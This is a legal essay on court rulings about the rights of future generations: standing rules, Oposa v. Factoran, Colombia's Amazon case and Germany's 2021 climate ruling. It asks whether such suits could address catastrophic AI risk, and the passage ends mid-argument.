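# Court rulings on the rights of future generations and their possible use against AI risk

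## What a court needs before it will hear a claim for people not yet born

Lawsuits for future generations ask a court to stop or change something now because it will affect people who do not yet exist. In the best-known early case, in 1993, the Supreme Court of the Philippines let children sue to protect the rainforest for themselves and for "generations yet unborn", a phrase quoted in Equal Futures. Claimants in at least two dozen countries have since made similar arguments, mostly about forests, mines and the climate, and some have won. A few lawyers and campaigners now ask whether the same arguments could apply to the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The answer depends largely on threshold rules that courts developed long before AI risk became a concern.

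Here, "future generations" means people not yet born. It excludes children now alive, as well as embryos and foetuses, which raise a different body of law. In *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*, Pedersen and Sulyok (2024) treat the rights of children and the interests of future generations as separate legal categories with separate state obligations, and complain that judges rarely keep them apart. Legal systems also differ on how far ahead to look. Some use a horizon of centuries, while Welsh government guidance asks public bodies to look at least 10 years ahead and preferably 25.

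Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on the main ways this could happen. For example, people could use AI systems to help make biological or chemical weapons, or the systems could come to operate outside anyone's control. The report notes that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

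People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have some reason to look to courts. Damages, the usual remedy for careless conduct, come after the harm, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim or pay them. Legislatures can act earlier, but they answer to living voters. A judge has to rule on a claim that is properly before her, and can in principle issue an injunction (an order to stop or to act) before any harm occurs. There is also an argument that the existing cases could apply to AI. Pedersen and Sulyok started from the hypothesis that the main legal difficulties in these suits have little to do with climate itself, and come from asking courts to bring long-term concerns into short-sighted decisions. If they are right, people suing over AI could draw on the same precedents but would face the same difficulties. But this was a working hypothesis, and the lawsuits they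 gathered to examine it are all environmental.

### Four threshold questions

A claimant must have standing, the right to have a court hear the claim, which depends on the claimant's connection to the alleged harm. The claim must also rest on a constitutional right, a statute, a treaty or a rule of judge-made law, because a moral wrong alone is not enough. The court will ask whether the matter is justiciable, meaning fit for a court to decide and not reserved to the legislature or the executive. It will also consider what it could order if the claimant won.

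A claimant can meet one of these requirements and fail another. *Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen 2025), a study of climate suits across the world, gives several examples. The Supreme Court of Alaska thought it "perverse public policy" to refuse people standing merely because many others suffer the same injury, but it still dismissed the young claimants' case as non-justiciable because the legislature and the executive had not yet settled the policy. In Pennsylvania, the claimants in *Funk v. Wolf* established standing under the environmental clause of the state constitution, and the court agreed that the clause protects future generations. They lost because the court did not think an order would remedy their injury.

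### The Article III test and its looser rivals

Standing is particularly hard to establish in the federal courts of the United States. Article III of the Constitution limits those courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring the plaintiff to have a personal stake. The classic statement of the test is in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), reprinted in Oxford University Press's *American Constitutionalism*. The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal and actual or imminent, not conjectural. The injury must be traceable to the defendant, and a favourable ruling must be likely to redress it. This last requirement, called redressability, means that courts must consider the remedy at the start of the case. *Juliana v. United States*, the best-known American youth climate suit, failed on redressability in 2020.

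The Supreme Court unanimously restated the test in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the agency's decision to relax the conditions for prescribing mifepristone, an abortion drug. None of them prescribed or used it, and the Court held that their sincere objection to it did not give them standing. It also repeated that causation is ordinarily much harder to show when the plaintiff complains about the government's regulation, or lack of regulation, of someone else. Anyone who sues a government for failing to restrain an AI company faces the same difficulty. The Court added that the associations could not create standing by spending money on studies and advocacy against the decision, which makes it harder for campaign groups of any kind to sue.

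In the same ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court responded to the suggestion that if these plaintiffs could not sue, nobody could. It said that this has never been a reason to find standing, and that some issues may belong to the political process. That is a reasonable enough answer to living doctors, who can vote and lobby, but people not yet born can do neither.

The Court still applies this formula. In January 2026, in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, it ruled 7–2 that a candidate for Congress could challenge his state's rules on mail-in ballots that arrive after election day. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority relied on a candidate's inherent interest in the integrity of the election. The Court will sometimes find a personal stake in a plaintiff's special position, but it is hard to see what special position a person worried about the next century could claim.

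Article III binds only federal courts. American state courts follow their own rules, and many other countries require far less. Kenya's 2010 constitution lets a person go to court when someone threatens the right to a clean and healthy environment, without showing that anyone has suffered loss or injury. Ecuador's constitution lets any individual, community, people or nation call on public authorities to enforce the rights of nature itself. Both examples come from *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, published in 2026 by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy.

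Courts outside the United States have also dismissed suits for lack of standing. Koistinen lists seven such dismissals, four by American courts and the others by courts in England and Sweden and the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### Three ways for future people to enter a case

An invented example helps here. A government licenses a dam above a town, and engineers agree that the concrete will give way in about 80 years. Hardly anyone whom the water would drown has been born. (The engineers' agreement is a luxury that no real claimant over AI would enjoy.)

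Future people might enter the case as right-holders with a representative. A parent, guardian or campaign group sues on behalf of those who will live in the town 80 years from now, and argues that the licence violates their right to life. The court then has to accept that people who do not exist can hold rights today, and that this claimant may speak for them. Some courts have accepted both points, but Koistinen reports that the European Court of Human Rights held in 2024 that the rights in its convention belong only to individuals currently alive.

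People not yet born might instead benefit from a case that living children bring over harm they will suffer later. A girl who is two today would be 82 when the dam fails. She sues for herself, and her victory would protect the unborn only because they will live in the same valley. The court doesn't have to recognise a new kind of right-holder, but it has to believe that she will still be alive and living there. Her lawyers might do better with an earlier harm. If today's licence means that the state will have to start emptying the town in 40 years, she will lose her home in middle age. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned along these lines about carbon emissions in 2021. *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, a post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, recommends this approach partly because it protects living persons, and so fits constitutions that put the human person at their centre.

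The law may also require the state to protect future people without giving anyone a personal right to that protection. For example, a dam-safety statute or a constitutional clause can oblige the state to keep a valley safe for future generations, but give neither them nor the present residents a claim of their own. German lawyers call such a duty objective. Somebody still has to bring the matter before a judge, and that party may have quite different interests. In an Australian case that Koistinen describes, a company went to court because the public authorities had refused consent for its mine. They had refused partly because the present generation would take the economic benefits and later generations would bear the burdens.

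The public trust doctrine, under which government holds certain natural resources in trust for the public, works similarly. It concerns what the trustee must do, so a court has less need to establish who the beneficiaries are, as Koistinen points out in a blog summary of the study, also called *Litigating for the future*. But American claimants have mostly failed to persuade courts to extend the doctrine from waterways to the atmosphere.

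Which of these is useful depends largely on when the harm will happen. If the dam will fail in 200 years, no living child can say she will be there when it does, so the claimant needs either a representative for the unborn or a state duty. If it will fail in 20, the present residents have a fairly ordinary claim, and the unborn add little to it. There is no agreed date for harm from AI. Many of those who expect a catastrophe expect it within the lifetime of people now alive, which favours living claimants, but those claimants cannot produce evidence comparable to the engineers' report.

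In the dam case, a federal judge applying Article III would probably turn away the representative of the unborn and doubt that the two-year-old's injury is imminent. The state duty would not help either, because a duty that gives nobody a right leaves no plaintiff who can claim an injury. The judge might well hear a homeowner who cannot sell his house because buyers have read about the dam's concrete, since his harm, though much the smallest, has already occurred.

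### Why a constitutional clause may not be enough

A constitutional reference to future generations might settle whether a court will hear such a claim, and many constitutions contain one. *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler, 2021) covers all national written constitutions and reports such references in 81 of 196, or 41%, as of 2021. That still seems to be the best worldwide count. Averchenkova and colleagues give "more than half" for the same year, but they cite Araujo and Koessler, who report 41%. The share is higher within the European Union, where the Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC, 2025) counts 15 of the 27 member states.

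A clause's effect in court depends on its type. Averchenkova and colleagues distinguish symbolic references, directive principles, state duties and rights. Kenya's preamble, which speaks of sustaining the environment for future generations, is symbolic. Malawi's constitution mentions "the rights of future generations", but as a directive principle, in a list of policy goals the state is to pursue progressively. Judges may therefore use the words to interpret other law but cannot enforce them. The Dominican Republic makes environmental protection for present and future generations a duty of the state. Bolivia grants individuals and collectives of present and future generations a right to a healthy environment.

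Even the stronger types of clause do not necessarily give anyone standing. They set out what the state owes, and a separate rule decides who may go to court about it. Kenyan claimants are well placed because Kenya has such a rule for the environment; the preamble alone would not have been enough. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to have the environment protected "for the benefit of present and future generations". On an ordinary reading, the living hold that right and the unborn only benefit from it. In their 2022 summary on Verfassungsblog, Araujo and Koessler wrote that most references to future generations worldwide amount to state duties, and that nobody had yet enforced an explicit recognition of future generations as right-holders. Courts had protected them through the rights of people now alive. Koistinen, however, credits Colombia's Supreme Court with recognising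 the rights of the unborn in 2018.

Claims about AI also face a problem of subject matter, because Araujo and Koessler found that the constitutional clauses on future generations concern the environment, natural resources, societal values and public finance. A claimant could try to fit human extinction under one of those headings, but the drafters had matters such as forests and debt in mind. The United States Constitution offers even less support, since it only refers to "posterity" in its preamble.

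### How common the claims have become

The number of climate suits worldwide has more than doubled since 2017, according to International IDEA, and references to future generations have spread with them. Koistinen found 83 climate cases (80 in the blog summary) in which the claimants or the court referred to future generations and a court or similar body had ruled on at least one point by the end of March 2025. The cases come from 24 countries, the European Court of Human Rights and two United Nations committees. More than a third are American.

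Judges have been less willing than claimants to invoke the rights of future generations. Claimants invoked these rights in 30 of the cases, and courts used the language of rights about future generations in 21. In 18 cases the claimants raised future generations but the judgment does not mention them. In another 14 the judges mentioned them only when summarising the claimants' arguments. Koistinen leaves open whether judges were reluctant to extend existing rights into the future or did not consider this a serious legal argument.

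These numbers measure how often lawyers use the argument, not how often it wins. A passing reference was enough to include a case in the dataset. Koistinen could read claimants' filings only where a public database held them, so the true number of cases in which claimants made the argument and the court did not address it is probably higher than 18.

The pattern by country is still fairly clear. American courts, which have the most cases, have largely declined to engage with arguments about future generations. Courts in Brazil, Colombia, India, Nepal and South Africa have been more willing to recognise that future generations have rights, or are owed duties, and to base their reasoning on this.

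## Suing in the name of the unborn in the Philippines and Colombia

*Oposa v. Factoran* began in 1990 as an attempt to end commercial logging across the Philippines. Children from several families, acting through their parents and joined by an environmental association, sued Fulgencio Factoran, the secretary of the environment. They asked a trial court in Metro Manila to order him to cancel every timber licence agreement in the country (the permits under which companies logged public forest) and to stop issuing or renewing them. They said they represented their own generation and those not yet born. Their lawyer, Antonio Oposa, was the father of three of the children. According to *Law as a creative tool against environmental degradation*, an article in the student newspaper Philippine Collegian, he took the idea from Edith Brown Weiss, an American scholar of international law.

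The children's complaint, as summarised by the Supreme Court of the Philippines in *Oposa vs. Factoran* (1993), relied mostly on figures for forest loss. Twenty-five years before the complaint, the country had about 16 million hectares of rainforest, roughly 53% of its land. Only 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained, or 2.8%, while the government had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares. The country was losing about 200,000 hectares of forest a year. According to Plihal's *Warrior Lawyer Profile* (2021), there were 92 licensed companies, and Oposa told the court that his three-year-old son would no longer be able to see these forests by the age of ten.

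No court tested those figures. The government's lawyers moved to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that the complaint identified no legal right and that logging was a political question. In July 1991 the trial judge agreed, adding that cancelling the licences would breach the constitutional ban on impairing contracts.

Factoran had wanted a trial. In *A Reaction to the Right to a Balanced and Healthful Ecology* (1994), his response to a law lecture, he recalled telling his lawyers to waive all technical objections and bring in the wood industry as the real opponent. His department could then have explained its forest policy almost as a neutral adviser to the court. The lawyers refused because they feared setting bad precedents for the government, and the procedural dispute that followed led to the most famous ruling on future generations.

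### What the Supreme Court decided

The children appealed, and on 30 July 1993 the Supreme Court ruled for them on every point the trial judge had decided. It found the legal right in Article II of the 1987 constitution, which directs the state to protect the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". This was bold because Article II is a declaration of principles. Lawyers had generally read its provisions as guidance for Congress that nobody could enforce directly, as the Philippine Collegian explains. The Court said that a right concerning self-preservation did not need to be written down, and that it carried a matching duty not to damage the environment.

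On the political question, the Court relied on another clause of the 1987 constitution, which obliges judges to decide whether any branch of government has gravely abused its discretion. It also rejected the argument about contracts, saying that a timber licence is only a permit, which the state may withdraw when the public interest requires.

The passage on standing is short, and nobody had asked for it. The government had not disputed that the children could bring a class suit (one in which a few people sue for a large group with a common interest), but the Court chose to rule on the matter anyway. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

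1. The constitution gives the people a right to a balanced and healthful ecology, in accord with the "rhythm and harmony of nature". The children are among the people, so they hold this right now.
2. That rhythm and harmony includes managing forests and other resources so that present and future generations have equitable access to them. The Court took this from the wording of the Administrative Code of 1987.
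3. Each generation therefore has a responsibility to the next to preserve it.
4. When the children assert their own right to a sound environment, they also perform their obligation to protect that right for later generations.
5. They may therefore sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for succeeding generations.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which treats filing a lawsuit as both exercising a right and performing a duty. Up to that point, the argument does not assume that people who do not yet exist hold rights, so it avoids the philosophical doubts about whether they can. But a duty towards later generations does not by itself confer a power to represent them. Someone who repairs a shared wall because she owes it to her neighbour does not thereby become the neighbour's agent in court. The Court needed another premise to reach its conclusion, and it did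 not supply one.

The argument also depends little on the plaintiffs being children. Every living Filipino holds the same right and owes the same duty, so a seventy-year-old could have brought the case on the same grounds. The children did make the suit easier to understand and harder to ignore.

Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed with the result in a separate opinion, but he observed that the class seemed to include everyone living in the country now or in the future. He read the majority as giving standing to anyone who could expect to benefit from the government action the claimants sought, which he called a beneficiaries' right of action. He said the question of whether such people must first complain to the responsible agency was left for later.

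He was more worried about the right itself. A "balanced and healthful ecology" could cover almost any environmental grievance, and he doubted that anyone could call it specific without stretching the word's meaning. He would have preferred the claimants to identify a more specific legal duty that the secretary had broken. Otherwise, he feared, judges would make social and economic policy without a standard to guide them.

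### What happened to the suit and the licences

The Court set aside the dismissal and said the children could amend their complaint to add the companies that held the licences. It did not cancel any licences or find that Factoran had broken the law. As courts do at this stage, it assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and left the proof to the trial.

After the case went back to the lower court, the claimants were free to bring in the licence holders and prove their case, but nobody took it further and there was no trial. University College Cork's *Oposa v. Factoran*, an entry in a case law database, confirms that no existing licence was cancelled as a result.

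Philippine forest policy became stricter in those years, and admirers of the case often give it some of the credit. Plihal writes that Factoran used the suit to order a logging ban in 1992. University College Cork dates the ban on logging old-growth forest to 1991, and adds that the government had stopped issuing new licences in the early 1990s. On either date, the ban came before the Supreme Court's ruling, so the ruling cannot have caused it. The pending suit might have helped, since it drew public attention to a minister who was already trying to reduce the timber industry's influence on policy.

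Factoran gave a different account of how concessions ended. He wrote that his department granted petitions to cancel local concessions where communities were organised and able to help guard the forest, as had happened in Gingoog City, Midsalip and several provinces. He also thought, from experience, that the Supreme Court had been wrong about the political question. Stronger courts, in his view, could just as easily have protected the loggers. One judge had blocked the government from banning a toxic pesticide, and another had twice restrained his department from holding illegally cut logs, which gave the logger time to remove them.

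Some large licences survived for years. The Philippine Star's *Supreme Court upholds Alvarez decision* (2007) reports that in April 2002 the environment secretary suspended the operations of the Paper Industries Corporation of the Philippines, the country's largest logging concession, on 75,545 hectares in Mindanao. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension in November 2006. Declining to interfere with the executive's decision to stop logging was much easier for the judges than doing what the Oposa children had wanted, which was to make an unwilling government cancel licences it had granted.

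The Supreme Court did not build much on its own ruling either. Dante Gatmaytan-Magno, a law professor at the University of the Philippines, calls *Oposa* an aberration. In *Artificial Judicial Environmental Activism* (2007), he examined four other environmental decisions of the Court, three of them later, and found it much more deferential to officials and developers. In one, from 2003, fishers challenged the environmental clearance for a power barge's mooring facility at Puerto Galera, a protected bay. The Court told them to take their complaint to the administrative authorities first. Feliciano had left that question open ten years earlier, and the Court answered it in the government's favour. In another, from 2004, it said that courts would not interfere in matters that the law leaves to an agency's expertise. Four decisions are a small sample, and Gatmaytan-Magno concedes that the Court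 sometimes ruled for the environment. Still, these cases suggest that the Court did not think it had changed the law in 1993.

### Did Oposa give the unborn standing?

Many lawyers say the case gave standing to the unborn themselves. According to *Beyond OPOSA* (2023), an article in the European Law Journal, it "gave legal standing to minors and unborn generations". Plihal states the doctrine more narrowly, as standing for current generations to sue on behalf of future ones. Plihal's version is closer to the judgment, because the Court said the children could sue for their successors and did not treat the successors as parties.

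Even the narrower version may claim too much. Gatmaytan-Magno had argued in an earlier article that the praise for *Oposa* rested mainly on a misreading of what the Court said. The critics mainly argue that living children alone would have won the same ruling. If Oposa had left the unborn out of his complaint, the children would still have had a constitutional right of their own, and the forests would still have been disappearing within their lifetimes. The Court would have given the same answers on the political question and the licences, and issued the same order. Its remarks about future generations were therefore unnecessary to the outcome, which makes them obiter dicta that later courts are free to disregard.

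This criticism seems right about the 1993 judgment. The case would have tested whether the unborn can be represented only if the living claimants had no claim of their own, for instance because the harm would not start for two centuries, but they did have one. A lawyer elsewhere who cites *Oposa* to show that unborn people can sue is relying on an unopposed remark in a case that never reached trial.

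In the Philippines, however, the remark later gained legal force. In 2010 the Supreme Court used its rule-making power to adopt special rules for environmental cases. Section 5 allows any Filipino citizen to file an action to enforce environmental laws "in representation of others, including minors or generations yet unborn". A citizen can sue alone and does not need to show any injury of their own. Philippine claimants can therefore rely on the rule and have little need for the reasoning in *Oposa*.

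The rule covers only the enforcement of environmental laws, so a claimant still has to identify such a law and show a breach of it. The rule lets her sue without giving the unborn any new right against the state. It applies only to Filipino citizens in Philippine courts, and it would not cover claims about anything other than the environment, including AI.

### Who speaks for people who cannot object

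The strongest judicial criticism of this arrangement came from within the same court, in a case that began in 2007. Two groups challenged a government contract that let Japan Petroleum Exploration look for oil and extract it in the Tañon Strait, a protected seascape. One petition was in the name of the strait's whales, dolphins and porpoises, joined by two women who called themselves the animals' stewards. Local fishing people filed the other for themselves, their families and "the present and future generations of Filipinos" similarly affected. According to the Asian Development Bank's case summary, *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait vs. Reyes*, the petitioners complained of ecological damage from the exploration.

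In *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait vs. Reyes* (2015), the Supreme Court of the Philippines declared the contract void. The majority saw no need to decide whether animals can sue, because the 2010 rules already allowed any citizen to sue as a steward of nature, so the two women could bring the case themselves.

Justice Marvic Leonen agreed with the result but wanted to narrow the rules on who could sue on behalf of others. In his concurring opinion in *Resident Marine Mammals* (2015), he described the petition for the animals as "feigned representation". The women were asking the Court to accept, with no way to check, that the animals had chosen them or would want what the women wanted. He noted that in Philippine civil law a person's legal personality begins at birth, with an exception for a child already conceived, and that only persons or legally authorised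 entities may be parties to a case. He was writing about dolphins, but people who will be born in 2100 are not persons under those provisions either, and only the citizen-suit rule lets anyone appear for them.

Leonen then turned to that rule and to *Oposa*, repeating three objections from an earlier opinion. A suit for the unborn may foreclose the arguments of people who could not take part in it. People's interests may conflict in ways that are political and so not for judges to resolve. And a court may oversimplify a complex issue because it cannot find out what future generations would want.

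The first of these is the most serious, because of a doctrine called res judicata. Once a court has finally decided a dispute, the parties and those they represented cannot bring it again. Leonen reasoned that if a citizen sues for generations yet unborn, the decision binds them too. An enthusiastic but careless claimant could therefore lose a case for people who never chose her or heard of it. The 2010 rules include some protection, though it does not help someone who will be born in 50 years. The court must issue an order describing the suit and inviting interested parties to intervene within 15 days, and the claimant may publish it in a newspaper or send it to the affected districts.

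Leonen's fear that judgments would stop future people from making their own assessment seems justified if the claimant loses or settles on poor terms. If she wins and the forest stays standing, later generations can still choose to cut it down, whereas they could not restore an old-growth forest that her generation had logged. A successful suit to prevent irreversible damage therefore usually leaves later people with more to decide. But stopping an oil project or a timber industry also reduces employment and tax revenue, and some of the people who lose out will be in the next generation. Leonen is right that a self-appointed representative has little reason to mention them.

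In practice, a defeat in 2015 may well bind nobody in 2065, because courts do not normally treat a judgment as settling a later dispute over different facts, and the facts about a forest or a sea will have changed greatly in half a century. People in 2065 would have to live with whatever had happened to the strait, but that would have happened without the lawsuit too. The risk of being bound therefore seems greatest in the years just after a judgment, when a better-prepared claimant might want to bring the same case again and find that she cannot.

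Leonen would have preferred to abandon *Oposa* altogether. Failing that, he would have allowed suits for the unborn only on four conditions, which he had first set out in *Arigo v. Swift*, an earlier environmental case:

- There is a clear legal basis for the representative suit.
- The concerns are actual ones and rest squarely on an existing legal right.
- There is no possibility of conflicting interests among the people represented, including those yet to be born.
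- The suit is absolutely necessary, because a threatened catastrophe is so imminent that it calls for immediate protection.

Taken literally, the condition about conflicting interests would end nearly every such case. Future Filipinos will include loggers and fishers, landowners and tenants, and some of them might always have wanted the other outcome. The condition about catastrophe is stranger, because it allows people to speak for the distant future only when the danger is already close. It would rule out a representative in a case like the dam that fails in 200 years, where the unborn most need one.

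He did not apply the test strictly himself. He accepted that the fishing people had standing for themselves and as representatives of present and future generations, because the exploration had already reduced their catch and the damage could last. These claimants had something to lose, which gave them a reason to argue the case properly, and their interest ran in the same direction as that of the people who would fish there later. That looks like a better safeguard than any of the four conditions. It also brings the law back to roughly where *Oposa* started, with living claimants who have a good case of their own. (On the two women he was less consistent. He wrote at one point that they had standing to speak for themselves, and later that they had none.)

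### Colombia's Amazon ruling

In Colombia, living claimants again sued over their own futures, but the judges gave the unborn a larger place in their reasoning and ordered the government to act. The Supreme Court of Justice issued the ruling, STC4360-2018, on 5 April 2018. Twenty-five children and young people had sued the president, several ministries and local authorities over deforestation in the Colombian Amazon. Dejusticia, a legal research and advocacy organisation in Bogotá, helped them bring the case as a *tutela*, a fast procedure that lets anyone ask a judge to protect a fundamental right.

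The claimants based their case on their own life spans. They would be adults from about 2041 to 2070 and old after that, and official projections showed Colombia growing steadily hotter over that time. They argued that the government, by failing to stop deforestation, which adds to the warming, was endangering their own rights to life, health, food and water. The government had also promised under the Paris Agreement to bring net deforestation in the Amazon to zero by 2020, and it was not on course to do so. A lower court in Bogotá rejected the claim because a *tutela* is meant for individual rights, and Colombian law provides a separate action for collective ones such as the environment. The Supreme Court reversed this decision and allowed the *tutela* because the damage to the forest was closely enough connected to the claimants' own fundamental rights.

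The court went further than it had to and said that fundamental rights also protect people not yet born, who deserve to enjoy the same environmental conditions as the living. It based the environmental rights of future generations on the solidarity of the human species and the intrinsic value of nature, and said that these rights limit what the present generation is free to do. It also declared the Colombian Amazon a "subject of rights", as Colombia's Constitutional Court had done earlier for the Atrato River.

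This is a clearer statement than anything in *Oposa*, where the unborn appear only as people to whom the children owe a duty. But it has the same weakness as a precedent, because the 25 claimants had rights of their own at stake and the Court had already found this enough for a *tutela*. An unsympathetic judge could set aside the passages about the unborn and reach the same result. Those passages do seem to have influenced the remedy, since part of it extends well beyond the claimants' lifetimes.

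The Court gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation in the Amazon, with the claimants and the affected communities taking part. The government also had five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact for the life of the Colombian Amazon", with measures to reduce deforestation and greenhouse gas emissions to zero. The Court told the Amazon's municipalities to update their land-use plans and the regional environmental agencies to prepare their own plans.

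These orders proved very hard to carry out. Officials held workshops and drafted documents, but a year after the ruling Dejusticia complained that the government had failed to comply and that the forest was still disappearing quickly. Much of the clearing takes place where the state has little control and armed groups, land speculators and cattle ranchers have more power. Deforestation fell in some later years and rose in others. The falls are hard to credit to the Court, because changes of government and the conduct of the armed groups also affected the figures.

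The Colombian judges at least ordered measures that a court could supervise. The lower court in Bogotá remained responsible for checking compliance, so the claimants could return to complain about missed deadlines without starting a new case. The Oposa children could also return to court, but only to begin the trial.

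## Germany's 2021 climate ruling and the protection of future freedom

In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the country's climate law partly unconstitutional because the law endangered the future freedom of people already alive. The court said that people not yet born do not have rights yet, whereas Colombia's Supreme Court had said three years earlier that they do. Lawyers usually call the German case *Neubauer*, after Luisa Neubauer, a climate activist and one of the complainants.

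The law, the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019, required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, and it set yearly limits until then for industry, transport, buildings and other sectors. The long-term goal was greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050, when Germany would emit no more than natural sinks absorb. For the years between 2030 and 2050, the Act did little more than require the federal government to set further yearly limits in 2025.

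### Who could complain

Anyone in Germany can lodge a constitutional complaint, but they must show that the law affects their own basic rights individually, directly and at present. In this case 45 people lodged four complaints. They included ten German children, a group living on German islands or near the coast, twelve people in Bangladesh and three in Nepal. Two environmental associations joined one of the complaints as "advocates of nature".

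The Court admitted the complaints of all 45 people but not those of the associations. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not provide for complaints like theirs. The judges conceded that its environmental clause would have more effect if associations could enforce it, but said that the legislature had not amended the constitution to allow this (para. 136).

The Federal Constitutional Court noted that the complainants were relying on their own rights, not those of unborn persons or future generations, who do not hold basic rights (*Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, 2021, English text, para. 109). The court added that the state's duty to protect life can include a duty to protect future generations, particularly where a process is irreversible. But this duty is "solely objective" (para. 146), so it gives nobody a personal claim.

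The living complainants still had to explain how a law about emissions up to 2030 affected them in 2021. The Court answered that a law can violate rights before the harm arrives if it starts a course of events that nobody can later correct (para. 108). The complainants could also rely on a harm that threatened almost everyone in the country, because a complainant does not have to be worse affected than other people (para. 110). The German test is much easier to meet on both points than the Article III test.

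The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could argue only that Germany owed them protection from global warming. They could not make the argument about future freedom that succeeded, because they would not live under the restrictions Germany might impose on its residents after 2030 (para. 132).

### The duty to protect life

Most of the complaints relied on the state's duty to protect life and health, which the Court derives from Article 2(2) of the Basic Law. The judges agreed that this duty extends to the dangers of climate change, and that Germany could not escape it by pointing out that no country can stop global warming alone. They then found no violation, because they review such duties very leniently. According to paragraph 152, the Court steps in only if:

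- the state has taken no precautions at all;
- its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the required protection; or
- its measures fall significantly short of the protection goal.

The Court shows this restraint because a duty to protect leaves open what the state should do, whereas a right against state interference forbids something definite, such as a search without a warrant. The Court thinks elected politicians should choose among the possible measures and weigh them against other interests.

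Germany passed each part of the test. A strategy that cut emissions without aiming for neutrality would have been manifestly unsuitable (para. 155), and adapting to climate change without trying to limit it would have been completely inadequate (para. 157), but parliament had done neither. On the last part, the complainants argued that only a limit of 1.5°C would protect them. The Court replied that climate scientists had compared the consequences of 1.5°C and 2°C without proving that the lower limit was necessary. Given the uncertainty, parliament could assume that flood defences, cooler cities and other adaptation would keep the remaining danger to health tolerable (paras 160–165). Studies also suggested that existing policies would cut emissions by only 51% or 52% by 2030 instead of 55%, but the judges thought there was still time to make up the difference (paras 169–170).

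The Court left open whether Germany owed any such duty to the complainants abroad. It said the last part of the test could not apply to them anyway, because Germany cannot build flood defences in Bangladesh, and a court cannot tell whether Germany's emission cuts fall short without knowing what adaptation is possible there (para. 181).

Some complainants also claimed a right to a minimum ecological standard of living. The judges accepted that basic rights require protection against environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", a phrase from their 2010 decision on a particle collider (para. 114). But they found that Germany had not ignored the threat, because it had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law (para. 115). A claimant will rarely win under this standard if the state has a plausible goal and some legislation, however serious the danger.

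### From a temperature limit to a carbon budget

The case then depended on Article 20a, the environmental clause, which requires the state to preserve the natural conditions that life depends on, partly out of responsibility towards future generations. The article is not one of the constitution's basic rights, and nobody can base a constitutional complaint on it alone (para. 112). The Court nevertheless called it binding law that judges can enforce. The judges reasoned that leaving parliament to decide what the article required would defeat its purpose, because elections push politicians towards short-term concerns and future generations have no voice in setting the political agenda (para. 206).

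Article 20a does not specify a temperature limit, so the Court took one from the Climate Change Act, whose first section adopts the Paris Agreement's aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The Court treated this aim as parliament's definition of what Article 20a requires, and therefore as a constitutional standard for judging the rest of the Act (paras 208–213). Parliament may choose another goal, but must do so openly.

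Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so scientists can estimate how much more the world can emit before it reaches a given temperature. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had estimated that the world could emit 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) from 2018 onwards for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying within 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, which advises the federal government, chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany 1.1% of the remaining emissions, equal to its share of the world's population. That left Germany 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards (para. 219).

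The Court compared this with the Act's yearly limits for 2020 to 2030, which added up to about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide makes up about 88% of that, or a little over 6 gigatonnes, so less than one gigatonne would be left after 2030 (paras 231–233). Germany emitted 1.251 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases in 1990, so even after a 55% cut it would still emit about 0.5 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2030. The Court concluded that the rest of the budget would barely last another year (para. 246).

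If anything, the Court's rounding favoured the government. With linear interpolation for the years in which the Act sets no limit for the energy sector, its yearly limits add up to about 7.4 gigatonnes, which would leave almost nothing.

The table shows that the choice of temperature matters more than the rounding. The figures for 1.5°C and 2°C are rough estimates, calculated by taking 1.1% of the world budget and subtracting two years of German emissions at the 2019 rate. The Court did not calculate them, though two of the complaints put the German budget at 3.465 gigatonnes, close to the figure for 1.5°C.

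| Warming limit | World budget from 2018 | German budget from 2020 | Left after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 420 gigatonnes | about 3.2 | overspent by about 3 |
| 1.75°C | not given in the order | 6.7 | about 0.5 |
| 2°C | 1,170 gigatonnes | about 11.5 | about 5.3 |

These estimates are very uncertain. According to the IPCC, uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower the world budget by 400 gigatonnes. Germany's 1.1% share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two-thirds of its whole budget. Sharing by population is also only one way to divide the world budget. Germany produces almost 2% of the world's yearly emissions, so a share based on current emissions would be nearly twice as large, while one based on past emissions might leave it with very little.

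Because of these uncertainties, the Court did not find that parliament had broken Article 20a. Emissions under the Act would nearly exhaust the Advisory Council's budget without exceeding it, and the budget figure was too imprecise to serve as an exact legal limit (paras 236–237). Parliament still could not ignore the figure, because the true budget could just as easily be smaller, and where the damage may be irreversible, parliament must consider even mere indications of danger if they are reliable enough (paras 228–229).

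### How future restrictions became a present violation

The complainants' arguments from the duty to protect life and from Article 20a failed, but they won with an argument that combined the carbon budget with their ordinary freedoms.

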